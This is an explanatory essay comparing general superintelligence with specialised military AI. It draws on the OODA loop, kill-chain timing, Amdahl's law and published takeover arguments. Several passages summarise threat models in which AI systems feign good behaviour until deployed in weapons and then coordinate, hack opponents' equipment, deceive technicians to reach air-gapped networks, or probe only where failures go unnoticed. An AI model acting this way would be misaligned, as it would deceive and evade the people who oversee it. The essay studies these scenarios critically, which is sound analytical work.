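# Would a superior general intelligence defeat specialised military AI? Speed and information processing in combat

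## Speed and information in combat, and two kinds of AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces find targets, guide weapons, plan operations or run supply lines. Much of it is built for a single job, such as picking out vehicles in satellite pictures or steering an interceptor towards an incoming missile. Large language models, a different kind of AI, developed alongside it in the 2020s. One such model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and draft a plan without being rebuilt for each task. Some writers expect this work to lead eventually to a machine that out-thinks people at everything, and argue that it would defeat any army, including one with the best specialised military AI. Others reply that thinking is only part of fighting, and that a weapon made for one task can be very hard to beat at that task.

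The two camps often have different contests in mind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI lump together systems with little in common, so people assume that an objection to one system applies to the rest. The same problem arises here, because the question of whether a superior general intelligence would defeat specialised military AI has at least three versions.

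In a direct contest, a general system controls one weapon and a specialised system controls another. For example, a language model might fly a fighter against a program trained only to dogfight. The general system could instead act as commander or engineer, writing, training and deploying specialised programs and replacing the ones that lose, perhaps without ever controlling a weapon itself. In the more alarming scenarios, a general system fights humans who have staffs and specialised tools such as automatic air defences and guided missiles.

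Evidence about one of these contests is weak evidence about the others. A general system that is bad at flying an aircraft may still be able to write a program that does it well. A machine may also defeat a human army by reading its communications, in which case the quality of the missile defences would not matter.

### General, specialised and superintelligent systems

Wood and colleagues borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives people set, learns from data and improves its own behaviour. A general-purpose AI handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. A specialised system is software or a weapon built and tested for one bounded task, such as intercepting missiles. Specialised systems are also called "narrow AI", though some specialised weapons run on hand-written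 rules and don't learn.

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds, according to whether the advantage lies in speed, numbers or quality of thought. Breadth and strength are separate properties. A chess program is far stronger than any human at chess but can do nothing else. Present-day language models handle a wide range of tasks, some much better than others. The argument about the invincible machine holds only if the machine has both breadth and strength.

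Some real products also have features of both kinds of AI. Palantir, an American software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation. As Wood and colleagues describe it, the platform feeds satellite, radar and acoustic data to separate models for images and for text, and lets an officer question the whole system in plain English. Its interface looks general but relies on specialised models, which is closer to the commander-and-engineer arrangement than to a duel.

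### Reliability and predictability

People who favour specialised systems usually say that these systems are more dependable, which covers both reliability and predictability. Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, including when it fails.

A weapon can be reliable or predictable without being both. In the Vietnam War the AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, had a success rate below 12 percent, according to Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. The missile was unreliable, but a prediction that it would miss would have been right about nine times in ten, and a pilot who knows such odds can plan with them. If each shot has an independent 12 percent chance of hitting, four missiles give about a 40 percent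 chance of at least one hit. An image recogniser that labelled 99 of 100 test pictures correctly, and misread the last for no reason its users could find, would be far more reliable than the Sparrow. But nobody could predict when it would make an error, so nobody could plan around it, and an enemy who discovered the trigger could cause the error at will.

The phrase "under stated conditions" matters a good deal. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-linked institute in Germany, Daniels (2021) pointed out that image recognition works poorly outside certain conditions. Raska likewise warns of brittle systems that do well in controlled settings but fail under surprise, deception or false data. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system met in training or testing and those it meets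 in use. A specialised system may well be more reliable than a general one within the conditions it was tested in and less reliable just outside them, where it has no test record.

### Boyd's loop

The belief that the faster thinker wins a fight owes most of its modern form to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who flew F-86 fighters at the end of the Korean War, taught air combat and later helped to design the F-16. In August 1976 he completed a briefing on what he called fast transients. Fighter designers had long concentrated on aircraft that gained energy, meaning they flew higher and faster. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) explains that Boyd wanted an aircraft that could also lose energy quickly, and could switch between the two before an opponent followed. A pursuer who cannot slow as sharply in a turn will overshoot and become the target.

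Boyd then moved from the aircraft to the pilot, and described fighting as a repeated cycle of four steps, the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. The pilot observes the other aircraft banking left. The pilot then orients, using training, experience and the positions of both aircraft to work out what the bank means, perhaps the start of a turn that will bring the enemy in behind. The pilot decides to turn inside it, and acts by moving the stick. By then the situation has changed for both pilots, and the loop starts again.

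Suppose one pilot completes the loop in two seconds and the other needs four. By the time the slower pilot's response takes effect, the faster one has already left the position it was meant to answer. The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a set of briefings that Air University Press published two decades after his death, Boyd argued that a faster rhythm also stops adversaries from forming a mental picture that matches what is happening to them. Their picture is out of date by the time they form it, so they over-react to some things and under-react to others. Each wrong move makes the next situation harder to read, and eventually the whole force may fall into disorder. "Getting inside" an opponent's loop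 means causing this confusion and disorder.

The main example was the Korean War, where F-86s supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for each loss of their own, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Boyd credited the F-86's bubble canopy, which let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him act on a decision sooner. Robinson, who had once relied on the ten-to-one figure in a book, now regards it as debunked. Of the newer estimates he collects, one is 5.8 to 1 and another is between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. Some MiGs crashed because they became unstable at very high speed, and American pilots caught others during take-off or landing, so these losses did not involve a contest between decision loops.

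Within the overall estimate of 5.8 to 1, the F-86s managed only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against everyone else. The opposing pilots differed in training and experience, while the canopy and controls were the same in both cases. When a critic pressed Boyd on Korea, he answered that the loop had come out of flight tests of two 1970s prototypes, the YF-16 and YF-17.

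Automation has revived the argument from speed. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, predicted "hyperwar", a conflict so automated that the loop shrinks to almost nothing. Husain, the founder of an AI company, described a battlefield divided into a grid. Software repeatedly computes the balance of forces in every cell and sends small units to wherever they can do the most damage with the least loss. No human staff could keep up with thousands of such calculations. Husain therefore concluded that a small force of drones under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at the critical points. Whether it could always do so depends heavily on accurate sensor data about each cell and on the drones being able to reach those points.

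Boyd's more careful readers object that speed was never central to his theory. Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", because people's background and experience shape what they notice, decide and do. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a fight in which side B has the inherently faster loop but has misread the situation. B rushes in the wrong direction, to A's advantage, and A keeps the initiative despite being slower.

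Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, takes this further. Information means little without the context that orientation supplies, and Johnson argues that software trained on past data lacks that context in war, where the enemy changes the rules. Johnson also cites Boyd's remark that in organisations the cycle grows longer at each higher level of command, and that the fast rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones or the force loses its coherence. A platoon that reacts in a second may get ahead of the plan it is part of. Software components that depend closely on one another are another hazard, because they react quickly and unpredictably, leaving little time to recover from an error.

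Raska argues that the main target is the opponent's orientation, and that a force relying on opaque software for its own orientation gives the enemy something to attack. False data then produces wrong actions at machine speed. Daniels points out that the best moment to act depends on what the other side is doing, so a force can decide too early. Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots in similar aircraft scales up to a war. Large headquarters observe, plan and act at the same time rather than in a loop, and they make big decisions only occasionally.

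The critics read Boyd correctly, but it is less clear that their point counts against a superior general intelligence. Orientation is a kind of thinking, so a machine that understood a war better than any general would win on Boyd's terms too. Johnson denies that machines can reach such an understanding, because they extrapolate from data and cannot reason their way to the best explanation of something new. That was a judgement on the machine learning of 2022, and the imagined superintelligence has the missing ability by definition. In a shorter version of the article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Johnson allowed that in a war between rival AIs the role of humans would be unclear and machine "genius" might change the nature of war.

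One part of the objection still holds, the part about the first O, observation. All thinking depends on observations, and an opponent can hide, jam or forge them. Better reasoning will fill some of the gaps, but not all.

### The kill chain

Boyd's four steps describe a mental process. For hitting a particular target, air forces use a more concrete list, the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, that within a few decades his service would be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Each step requires some thinking and some work that thinking alone cannot do.

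| Step | Thinking | Sensing, communication, movement and flight |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Choosing where to look; recognising a possible target | Moving a sensor into place, scanning, sending the data |
| Fix | Matching the image to landmarks of known position | A further scan, or a satellite position signal |
| Track | Judging that it is still the same object; predicting its path | Keeping a sensor over it |
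| Target | Weighing the target's value and the risk to civilians; choosing a weapon; approving the strike | Messages between headquarters and crews |
| Engage | Steering and last corrections | Flight of the aircraft and of the weapon |
| Assess | Interpreting the new images | Another pass by a sensor, sometimes a visit on the ground |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) describes how this chain worked in the 1999 air war over Kosovo. Controllers diverted a U-2 spy plane from another task to scan a new spot. Analysts at an air base in California studied the plane's images, which then went to the operations centre at Vicenza in Italy. Officers there decided whether to strike and passed the target's details to aircraft orbiting nearby. At best, the process took 12 minutes. General John Jumper, who headed the Air Force's combat command, wanted "single-digit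 minutes". He proposed connecting the sensors to one another, cutting out steps and automating the judgement of what the sensors saw, though only the last of these makes the thinking itself faster.

The last link, finding out what a strike had achieved, was the slowest. It took much longer than the strike itself, which took minutes when planes were overhead. To count the Serbian armoured vehicles and guns that NATO had destroyed, experts had to visit the sites, because they could not be sure from the air which wrecks were decoys or whether the Serbs had dragged others away.

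The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses the term dynamic targeting for strikes on targets that appear without warning. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about well in advance, and normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Analysis and staff work take up far more of that period than flight does, so faster thinking can save more time here, although some of the hours go to fuelling, loading and crew schedules.

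### How much time faster thinking can save

A little algebra puts a limit on what speed of thought can buy. Let one full cycle take a time T, and let thinking make up a share p of it. The thinking then takes pT and everything else takes (1 − p)T. If a machine thinks s times as fast, the thinking shrinks to pT/s while the rest stays as it was, and the new cycle takes T × ((1 − p) + p/s). Dividing the old time by the new gives the factor by which the whole cycle speeds up:

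speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is the most that even instant thought could achieve.

If 4 minutes of a 20-minute cycle are spent thinking, p is 0.2. Instant thought would shorten the cycle to 16 minutes, making it 1.25 times as fast. If 18 minutes are spent thinking, p is 0.9, and instant thought would shorten the cycle to 2 minutes, making it 10 times as fast.

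| Thinking in a 20-minute cycle | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 minutes | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 18 minutes | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. With 18 minutes of thinking, a machine 100 times faster than the staff it replaces gets more than nine-tenths of the gain from an infinitely fast one. The share p also depends on what people let the machine take over. If 6 of those 18 minutes belong to a human commander whose approval the law or the rules require, the machine can speed up only the other 12, and the ceiling falls from 10 to 2.5.

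Faster thinking saves a lot of time against humans, who think slowly, but it may save very little against another machine. Suppose a specialised system needs one second of thought in a cycle that also includes 16 minutes of scanning, messages and flight. An opponent that thinks instantly but needs the same 16 minutes for everything else finishes one second sooner, a gain of about a tenth of one percent. Any advantage a superintelligence has over such a system in that setting must therefore come from better decisions. Latency, the delay between receiving information and acting on it, matters again when the physical steps are very short, as when a gun fires at a missile seconds from impact. In such cases, a small program built for the job may well be quicker than a large general one.

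The formula holds the other steps fixed, but a cleverer planner might change them. The aircraft over Kosovo were already orbiting near their targets, so they didn't have to fly from base. If a planner positions drones and sensors well enough to cut the 16 physical minutes to 8, instant thought reduces the 20-minute cycle to 8 minutes, a speedup of 2.5 times instead of the 1.25 the formula allowed. Steps can also overlap if, for example, an aircraft sets off before the analysis is complete. These gains require equipment as well as planning, since the drones must be available and have enough fuel to wait.

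The length of a cycle also does not determine how many cycles a force can run at once. Software that reads a thousand images at once may find a thousand times as many targets without making any one strike faster. Strike rates, like those of the 2026 war in Iran, measure how many cycles a force completes, not how fast it makes each decision, and they stop rising when the force runs out of aircraft, missiles or crews.

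## The argument that a superior general intelligence would win

The limit on what fast thinking can save applies to a machine that only thinks faster. Writers who expect a superintelligence to win wars imagine one that also thinks better, runs as many copies of itself as it can find computers for, and designs weapons that nobody has prepared for. Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that even machines no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them. The bleakest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

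None of these writers set out to compare general AI with specialised military AI. Applied to that comparison, their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. A machine can be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Winning a war depends heavily on cognitive tasks, such as planning, deceiving, breaking into computers and designing weapons.
3. A machine without a body can still get hold of money, human helpers, factories and robots.
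4. It can build, copy or seize specialised systems, so its opponents cannot count on being the only ones to have them.
5. It gets far enough ahead before anyone can stop it or catch up.

If all five hold, the machine defeats any army, including one with the best specialised military AI.

### Where the premises come from

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticises the argument but fairly explains why people accept its starting point. In his talk *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski (2016) notes that thinking minds exist, that they are made of ordinary matter, and that no known law limits minds to human-level intelligence. Similarly, people build motorcycles that are faster than a cheetah, the fastest land animal that evolution has produced.

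Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence would help a commander in different ways. A speed superintelligence running at ten thousand times human speed would do a year of staff work in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds, could assign a separate mind to every intercepted phone call. A quality superintelligence might see a plan that no general staff would find, however long it worked.

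MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that thinking well helps in fighting well, because designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks. People also build submarines and develop medicines with brains that evolved for neither, so some problem-solving ability must carry over from one field to another. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine might develop: strategy, hacking, social manipulation, technological research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI itself.

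Karnofsky's argument rests mostly on the number of AI copies that could be run. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky divided the computing needed for training by the amount one copy would use in a year. He estimated that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, although the copies would be office workers rather than soldiers. They could make money, recruit people to rent property for them, and use it as a headquarters for developing weapons and building robots.

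The most important premise here is that a superior general intelligence could build, copy or seize specialised systems. Copying is the easiest of the three, because a thief can copy a missile's guidance program in seconds, but the thief would still need a missile to run it on. Building supplies the missile as well, but requires factories, materials and a test range. Seizing an opponent's weapons through their own software would be the quickest route wherever it worked. Karnofsky thinks that enough AIs could break into computers worldwide and eventually disable or control most other people's equipment. Weapons with no network connection would be harder to take. In all three cases, specialised systems still do the fighting, while the superintelligence acts as commander or engineer.

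Bostrom calls the lead in the last premise a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. An AI could gain it by improving itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Karnofsky describes a slower route, in which AIs behave well while people install them in companies, vehicles and weapons, then act together once they expect to succeed. He compares this to a revolution, whose supporters mostly hold off attacking until they see a real chance of success.

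Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know how, but they compare a war with a superintelligence to a beginner's game against the chess program Stockfish. The beginner can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. Chess is an unusually favourable comparison for them because both players start with equal forces and see the whole board. Still, critics accept the claim that a superintelligence would win more readily than the rest of the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a hostile review, agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but attacks other premises.

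The philosopher Adam Bales is more cautious in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which distinguishes three meanings of defeat. AI systems might control what people do, deprive them of the means to live decent lives, or take away humanity's say in how civilisation develops. Bales finds that the most radical kinds of defeat require extremely powerful AI, and calls the case for expecting such AI speculative.

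### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Military writers reached a related conclusion without assuming a superintelligence. Amir Husain's prediction of hyperwar goes back to "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article he wrote with John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, for *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the wars they imagined, in which swarms of autonomous weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks. In the Indian magazine *Force*, Husain and Allen wrote that the main result would be the "minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes of war.

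At a Pentagon seminar in 2021, General Allen recommended moving quickly through Boyd's loop as a critical part of American strategy, according to a summary by the research firm NSI. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) also called for AI that is safer and easier to explain. The two aims conflict because people have no time to follow an explanation of a decision that takes milliseconds.

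Chinese officers have written about the same threshold. In *Hyperwar*, Paul Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Army Command College, who predicted a "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and people must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains how this might happen. A human commander can direct only a few subordinates, so armies group three to five units into a larger one and repeat this at each level. With four subordinates each, commanders need seven levels to reach 10,000 soldiers. Software could direct 10,000 drones with no levels in between, so they could scatter when attacked and then converge again from all sides.

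Armies might give up control under pressure even if they don't want to. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre recalled Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how America would respond if its rivals used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates as suddenly as the stock market crashes that trading programs have caused. Exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can do the same in a war. He expects armies to take decades to hand over control, and thinks it will happen first in computer networks, where logistics don't slow an attack.

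Hyperwar would show that machines can outpace human commanders, but this is much weaker than the full argument. A program that coordinates a swarm does not need to write essays, negotiate or understand anything beyond the swarm. The writing on hyperwar therefore offers some support for the idea that thinking wins wars, but almost none for the idea that general systems beat specialised ones.

Some critics doubt that such a war is possible at all. Moyer, in *On War and Hyperwar*, complains that too much discussion of future war is speculation inspired by science fiction. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine asks whether computation can reproduce intelligence at all. It cites the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who argues that machines manipulate symbols without understanding them and so will never carry knowledge from one field to another. If Bishop is right, machines will never move smoothly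 between kinds of fighting. The essay takes no side on his argument, which progress since GPT-4 has made harder to defend. General-purpose models now do well in many fields without being rebuilt for each one, whether or not they understand anything in Bishop's sense.

The most recent military version of the full argument is weak for a different reason: a superintelligence loses most of its advantage when the opponent has one too. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, calls such a machine unstoppable for any side that lacks one. Yet in the scenario that opens the article, America and China both have one by 2030. When the American machine takes over its country's defences, the Chinese machine responds within 12 hours, and together they wreck civilisation so thoroughly that neither country knows who won.

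### Humans with AI on their side

A human army will also have AI long before it meets a superintelligence. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman built their objection on this point. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) distinguishes AI with short-term goals from AI that plans over years. People can judge a short-term system's output on its merits, whether it is a program, a bridge design or a won game of chess, but nobody can judge a long-term system's strategies with confidence until they have run their course.

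The essay compares two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI. Barak and Edelman accept that AI engineers may well outclass human ones. But both firms have AI engineers, so the all-AI firm wins only if its chief executive is much better than the human one. If the firms were armies, the human-led side would have AI-designed interceptors, AI analysts and software that AI has searched for flaws, so a superintelligence that could easily defeat today's armies might not defeat that one.

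Barak and Edelman give two reasons why humans could keep up. First, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a commander might understand a plan that only a machine could have found. Undergraduates, for example, learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. Second, researchers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a system with long-term goals, which would give people much of its ability without those goals.

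Karnofsky's essay contains a reply to all of this, which is that the AI helpers might not stay loyal. If AIs everywhere could coordinate and shared goals that people didn't, the systems advising the human commander would be on the other side, and adding more of them would weaken the human army. This is less of a danger with small specialised systems. A program that steers an interceptor has no plans of its own, although someone could still tamper with it.

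Another weakness concerns the human part of the team. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. A human who lets the program choose every move will play as well as the program, but an army that worked this way would have handed its decisions to machines, as the hyperwar writers predicted.

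A reader commenting below Barak and Edelman's essay raises a simpler objection, that the machine needs only one plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible plan fails. How much this helps the machine depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each plan has a 5 percent chance of success and failed attempts go unnoticed. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If the first failure exposes the machine and its opponents shut it down, the chance stays at 5 percent. Failed probes of a computer network often go unnoticed, but an open attack on an army would expose the machine. A patient machine would therefore stick to attempts it could repeat without being caught.

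### How far ahead a better mind can see

Barak and Edelman also argue that superior intelligence gives less of an advantage as plans stretch further into the future. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple rules by a wide margin for a few days and then gradually lose their advantage. Companies and countries are even harder to predict because they involve many people who react to one another.

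The mathematics of growing errors shows how severe the problem can be. Let e be the error in the first measurement, and suppose it doubles every hour. After t hours the error is e × 2^t. If the forecast stays useful until the error reaches E, its useful life is the value of t at which e × 2^t = E:

t = log₂(E / e)

Now make the measurement k times more precise, so that the first error is e/k:

t = log₂(kE / e) = log₂(E / e) + log₂(k)

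Making the measurement k times more precise adds only log₂(k) hours. For k = 1,000, that is 9.97 hours, because ten hourly doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each further thousandfold improvement adds about ten more hours, so a measurement a million times more precise adds about 20 hours and one a billion times more precise adds about 30.

Errors don't always grow this way. The table compares four invented cases. In the first two, the useful error is 1,000 times the initial one. The captain needs to know the ship's position to within 1 kilometre and has measured its speed to within 0.1 kilometres an hour.

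| Problem | How the error grows | Useful forecast | With 1,000 times the precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confused battle among many small units | Doubles every hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| A large weather system | Doubles every two days | 20 days | 40 days |
| A ship on a steady course | By the same amount each hour | 10 hours | 10,000 hours |
| A defender who tosses a coin to choose a road | No pattern to measure | None | None |

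The one-hour figure for a battle is a guess, and the real value must vary with the size of the forces and the terrain. But errors do multiply in battle. For example, a lost message can delay a company, which leaves a bridge open for an enemy column to cross. Errors also multiply in alliances and escalation, over weeks or months, because each government reacts to what it thinks the others intend.

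Many other military problems don't behave like this. A ballistic missile that doesn't manoeuvre after burnout follows a path that a computer can predict well. A flaw in a computer program will usually still be there tomorrow if nobody finds it. Designing a better seeker or a cheaper drone takes a long time, but engineers can test each part as they go, and a mistake in one part doesn't double every hour. Extra intelligence helps much more with such problems. Most of them are engineering problems, which Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at, and a side with better engineering may not need a brilliant long-term plan.

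Trends can also be predictable when individual events are not. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on 10 July can still say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, nobody can foresee each battle of a long war, but a country that builds five times as many aircraft as its enemy has a large advantage. A competent human can see such trends too, so a superintelligence has to change them to gain an advantage, for instance by building aircraft factories faster.

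The calculation also assumes that the planner measures once and then commits. A planner who can measure again needs to predict events only until the next correction. An interceptor cannot predict where a dodging target will be in a minute, so it keeps measuring the target's position and adjusting its course. If errors in predicting a battle double every hour, a commander who revises the plan every ten minutes will be much less affected by them than one who revises it each morning. Unpredictability therefore weakens the case for planning years ahead and strengthens the case for quick reactions, at which specialised systems are already good.

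Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from human careers. The average chief executive of a firm with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2, though they earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. The figures suggest that the people who choose executives also value other qualities. They don't show that more intelligence would be useless to an executive who had those qualities, and they cover only the human range, which includes no thousandfold differences in speed.

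### Defences, deterrence and occupation

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger asks what a country would gain by being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that some use for human-level machines and others for superintelligence. Weisiger starts from the point that better foresight is least useful against someone who chooses to be unpredictable, and expects AGI to bring real advantages that fall well short of easy victory.

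In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy chooses between options at random, with set odds. For example, an attacker might have two roads to a city, while the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker cannot work out which road is open, however intelligent it is. An attack that always succeeds on the open road and always fails on the blocked one works half the time. If a cleverer attacker could also win 40 percent of its battles on the blocked road, its overall chance of success would rise from 50 percent to (100 + 40)/2, or 70 percent, leaving a 30 percent chance of defeat.

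Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. German planners deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent their tanks through the Ardennes. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner and moved forces there, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best one available, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

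Acting at random protects a defender only against having its choices guessed. A superintelligence might find a route that the defender never thought of blocking. Good poker players bluff unpredictably, but in 2019 the program Pluribus still beat leading professionals, partly by randomising its own play better than they did. Pluribus played thousands of hands, enough for its advantage to outweigh bad luck. A superintelligence in a war may get only a few attempts that matter, unless it can break the war into many small fights and survive losing some of them.

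Weisiger also argues that an attacker would suffer heavy losses even on the best possible route through prepared defences, because modern defenders spread out, hide, combine different weapons and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger concedes that fast drone swarms or near-perfect surveillance might change this, but expects opponents to respond, as both sides have in Ukraine with jamming and simple netting. Enemies will also target whatever gives one side its advantage, so an army built around AGI would constantly lose drones and sensors, and would be limited by how fast factories could replace them.

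MIRI's reply to Cegłowski suggests an answer by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side. Each counter-measure starts a new round of invention, and a superintelligence might finish several rounds while human engineers were still studying the first. But it would have to get each new design into production before the design could make a difference at the front, so the argument again depends on the fifth premise, and here on which side can manufacture new designs faster.

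Weisiger thinks networks are the most plausible place for AI to have a dramatic advantage. But important systems are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to reach them. People have done it, though. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached an isolated network through infected USB drives. An AGI that can hire or deceive a technician could do the same, though this takes longer than attacking over a network and can fail.

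Nuclear weapons let a much weaker side inflict intolerable damage. Suppose a country hides 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, which leaves an 87 percent chance that at least one survives. Even with a 99.9 percent success rate, that chance is still 18 percent. Weisiger concludes that no rational government would attempt such an attack. But the calculation assumes independence, and a single flaw in the command network could stop all 200 warheads at once. A superintelligence should be good at finding such a flaw.

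Deterrence also works only on an attacker with something to lose. Weisiger writes about governments that own an AGI and could lose their cities. Karnofsky writes about AIs that fight for themselves, with copies in many countries and perhaps underground. Losing electricity and chip factories might deter such AIs more than losing any city. Human leaders might also not know whom to strike if the AIs ran on servers in their own country.

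The force of Weisiger's last objection depends on the same difference. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to establish the government it wanted in either country. A state with an AGI could win every battle and face the same resistance afterwards, perhaps with more distrust if people thought machine-written propaganda was everywhere. An attacker that wants obedient citizens has to overcome this resistance. But Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes killing or forcibly containing everyone, and neither requires consent.

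### Emus, cats and the meaning of power

Cegłowski uses animals to argue that cleverness often fails against a less clever opponent. Stephen Hawking could have studied cats for years and still failed to talk one into a carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The birds avoided open battle and scattered, and the soldiers gave up.

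MIRI answers that a machine can pay someone online to put a cat in a carrier. People are easier to influence than cats, because they respond to money, threats and arguments. In response to the emu example, MIRI points to the long history of human pest control. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, then with traps and poison, and later with birth control. They have also engineered mosquitoes whose genes could drive a species to extinction.

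The emu campaign was a poor test of intelligence against instinct. The army sent a handful of men with two machine guns, and Australia could give up without losing much. A bounty scheme in 1934 then paid for about 57,000 dead birds in six months. Cegłowski's example does show that a more intelligent side can lose when it commits few resources and brings the wrong tools. A superintelligence might be in that position at the start of a conflict, with excellent plans and very little equipment. Humans would then have a period in which they could win, and its length would depend on how quickly the machine could acquire the equipment it lacked.

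Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the word "intelligence" hides this gap. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they replace it with two ideas, capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. A program that picks the best target for a gun battery has a capability, but it has power only when someone connects it to the guns and lets it fire. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary.

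History gives the distinction some support. Barak and Edelman observe that people today have much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. They add that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on. A single brilliant machine cut off from industry would be in a weak position. MIRI responds that the machine would start with all of humanity's recorded knowledge, and that a server rack could hold many minds as capable as Einstein's, which would share each new skill instantly. Recorded knowledge does not include everything a factory foreman or a gun crew knows, so the machine would still have some of this disadvantage.

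The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this gap would not last. The group, which forecasts very fast AI progress, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which any list of things it cannot do would soon be out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a sudden take-off, and describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than offering a point-by-point rebuttal. They expect people and organisations to keep most control. That expectation is weakest in war, because Work's question gives each army a reason to connect the program to the guns before its rivals do.

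### What each side expects to see

Nobody can test the war scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but the two sides should expect different results from smaller contests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills matter in war, since a commander wants to predict what the enemy's government will do and persuade its soldiers to stop fighting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, opposes the worldview behind these predictions.

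Other forecasts follow from the positions above, even where the writers did not spell them out:

| Contest | Expected by those who think general intelligence wins | Expected by their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Long strategic contests with many players | The machine's lead grows as the contest goes on | The lead shrinks as the planning horizon lengthens |
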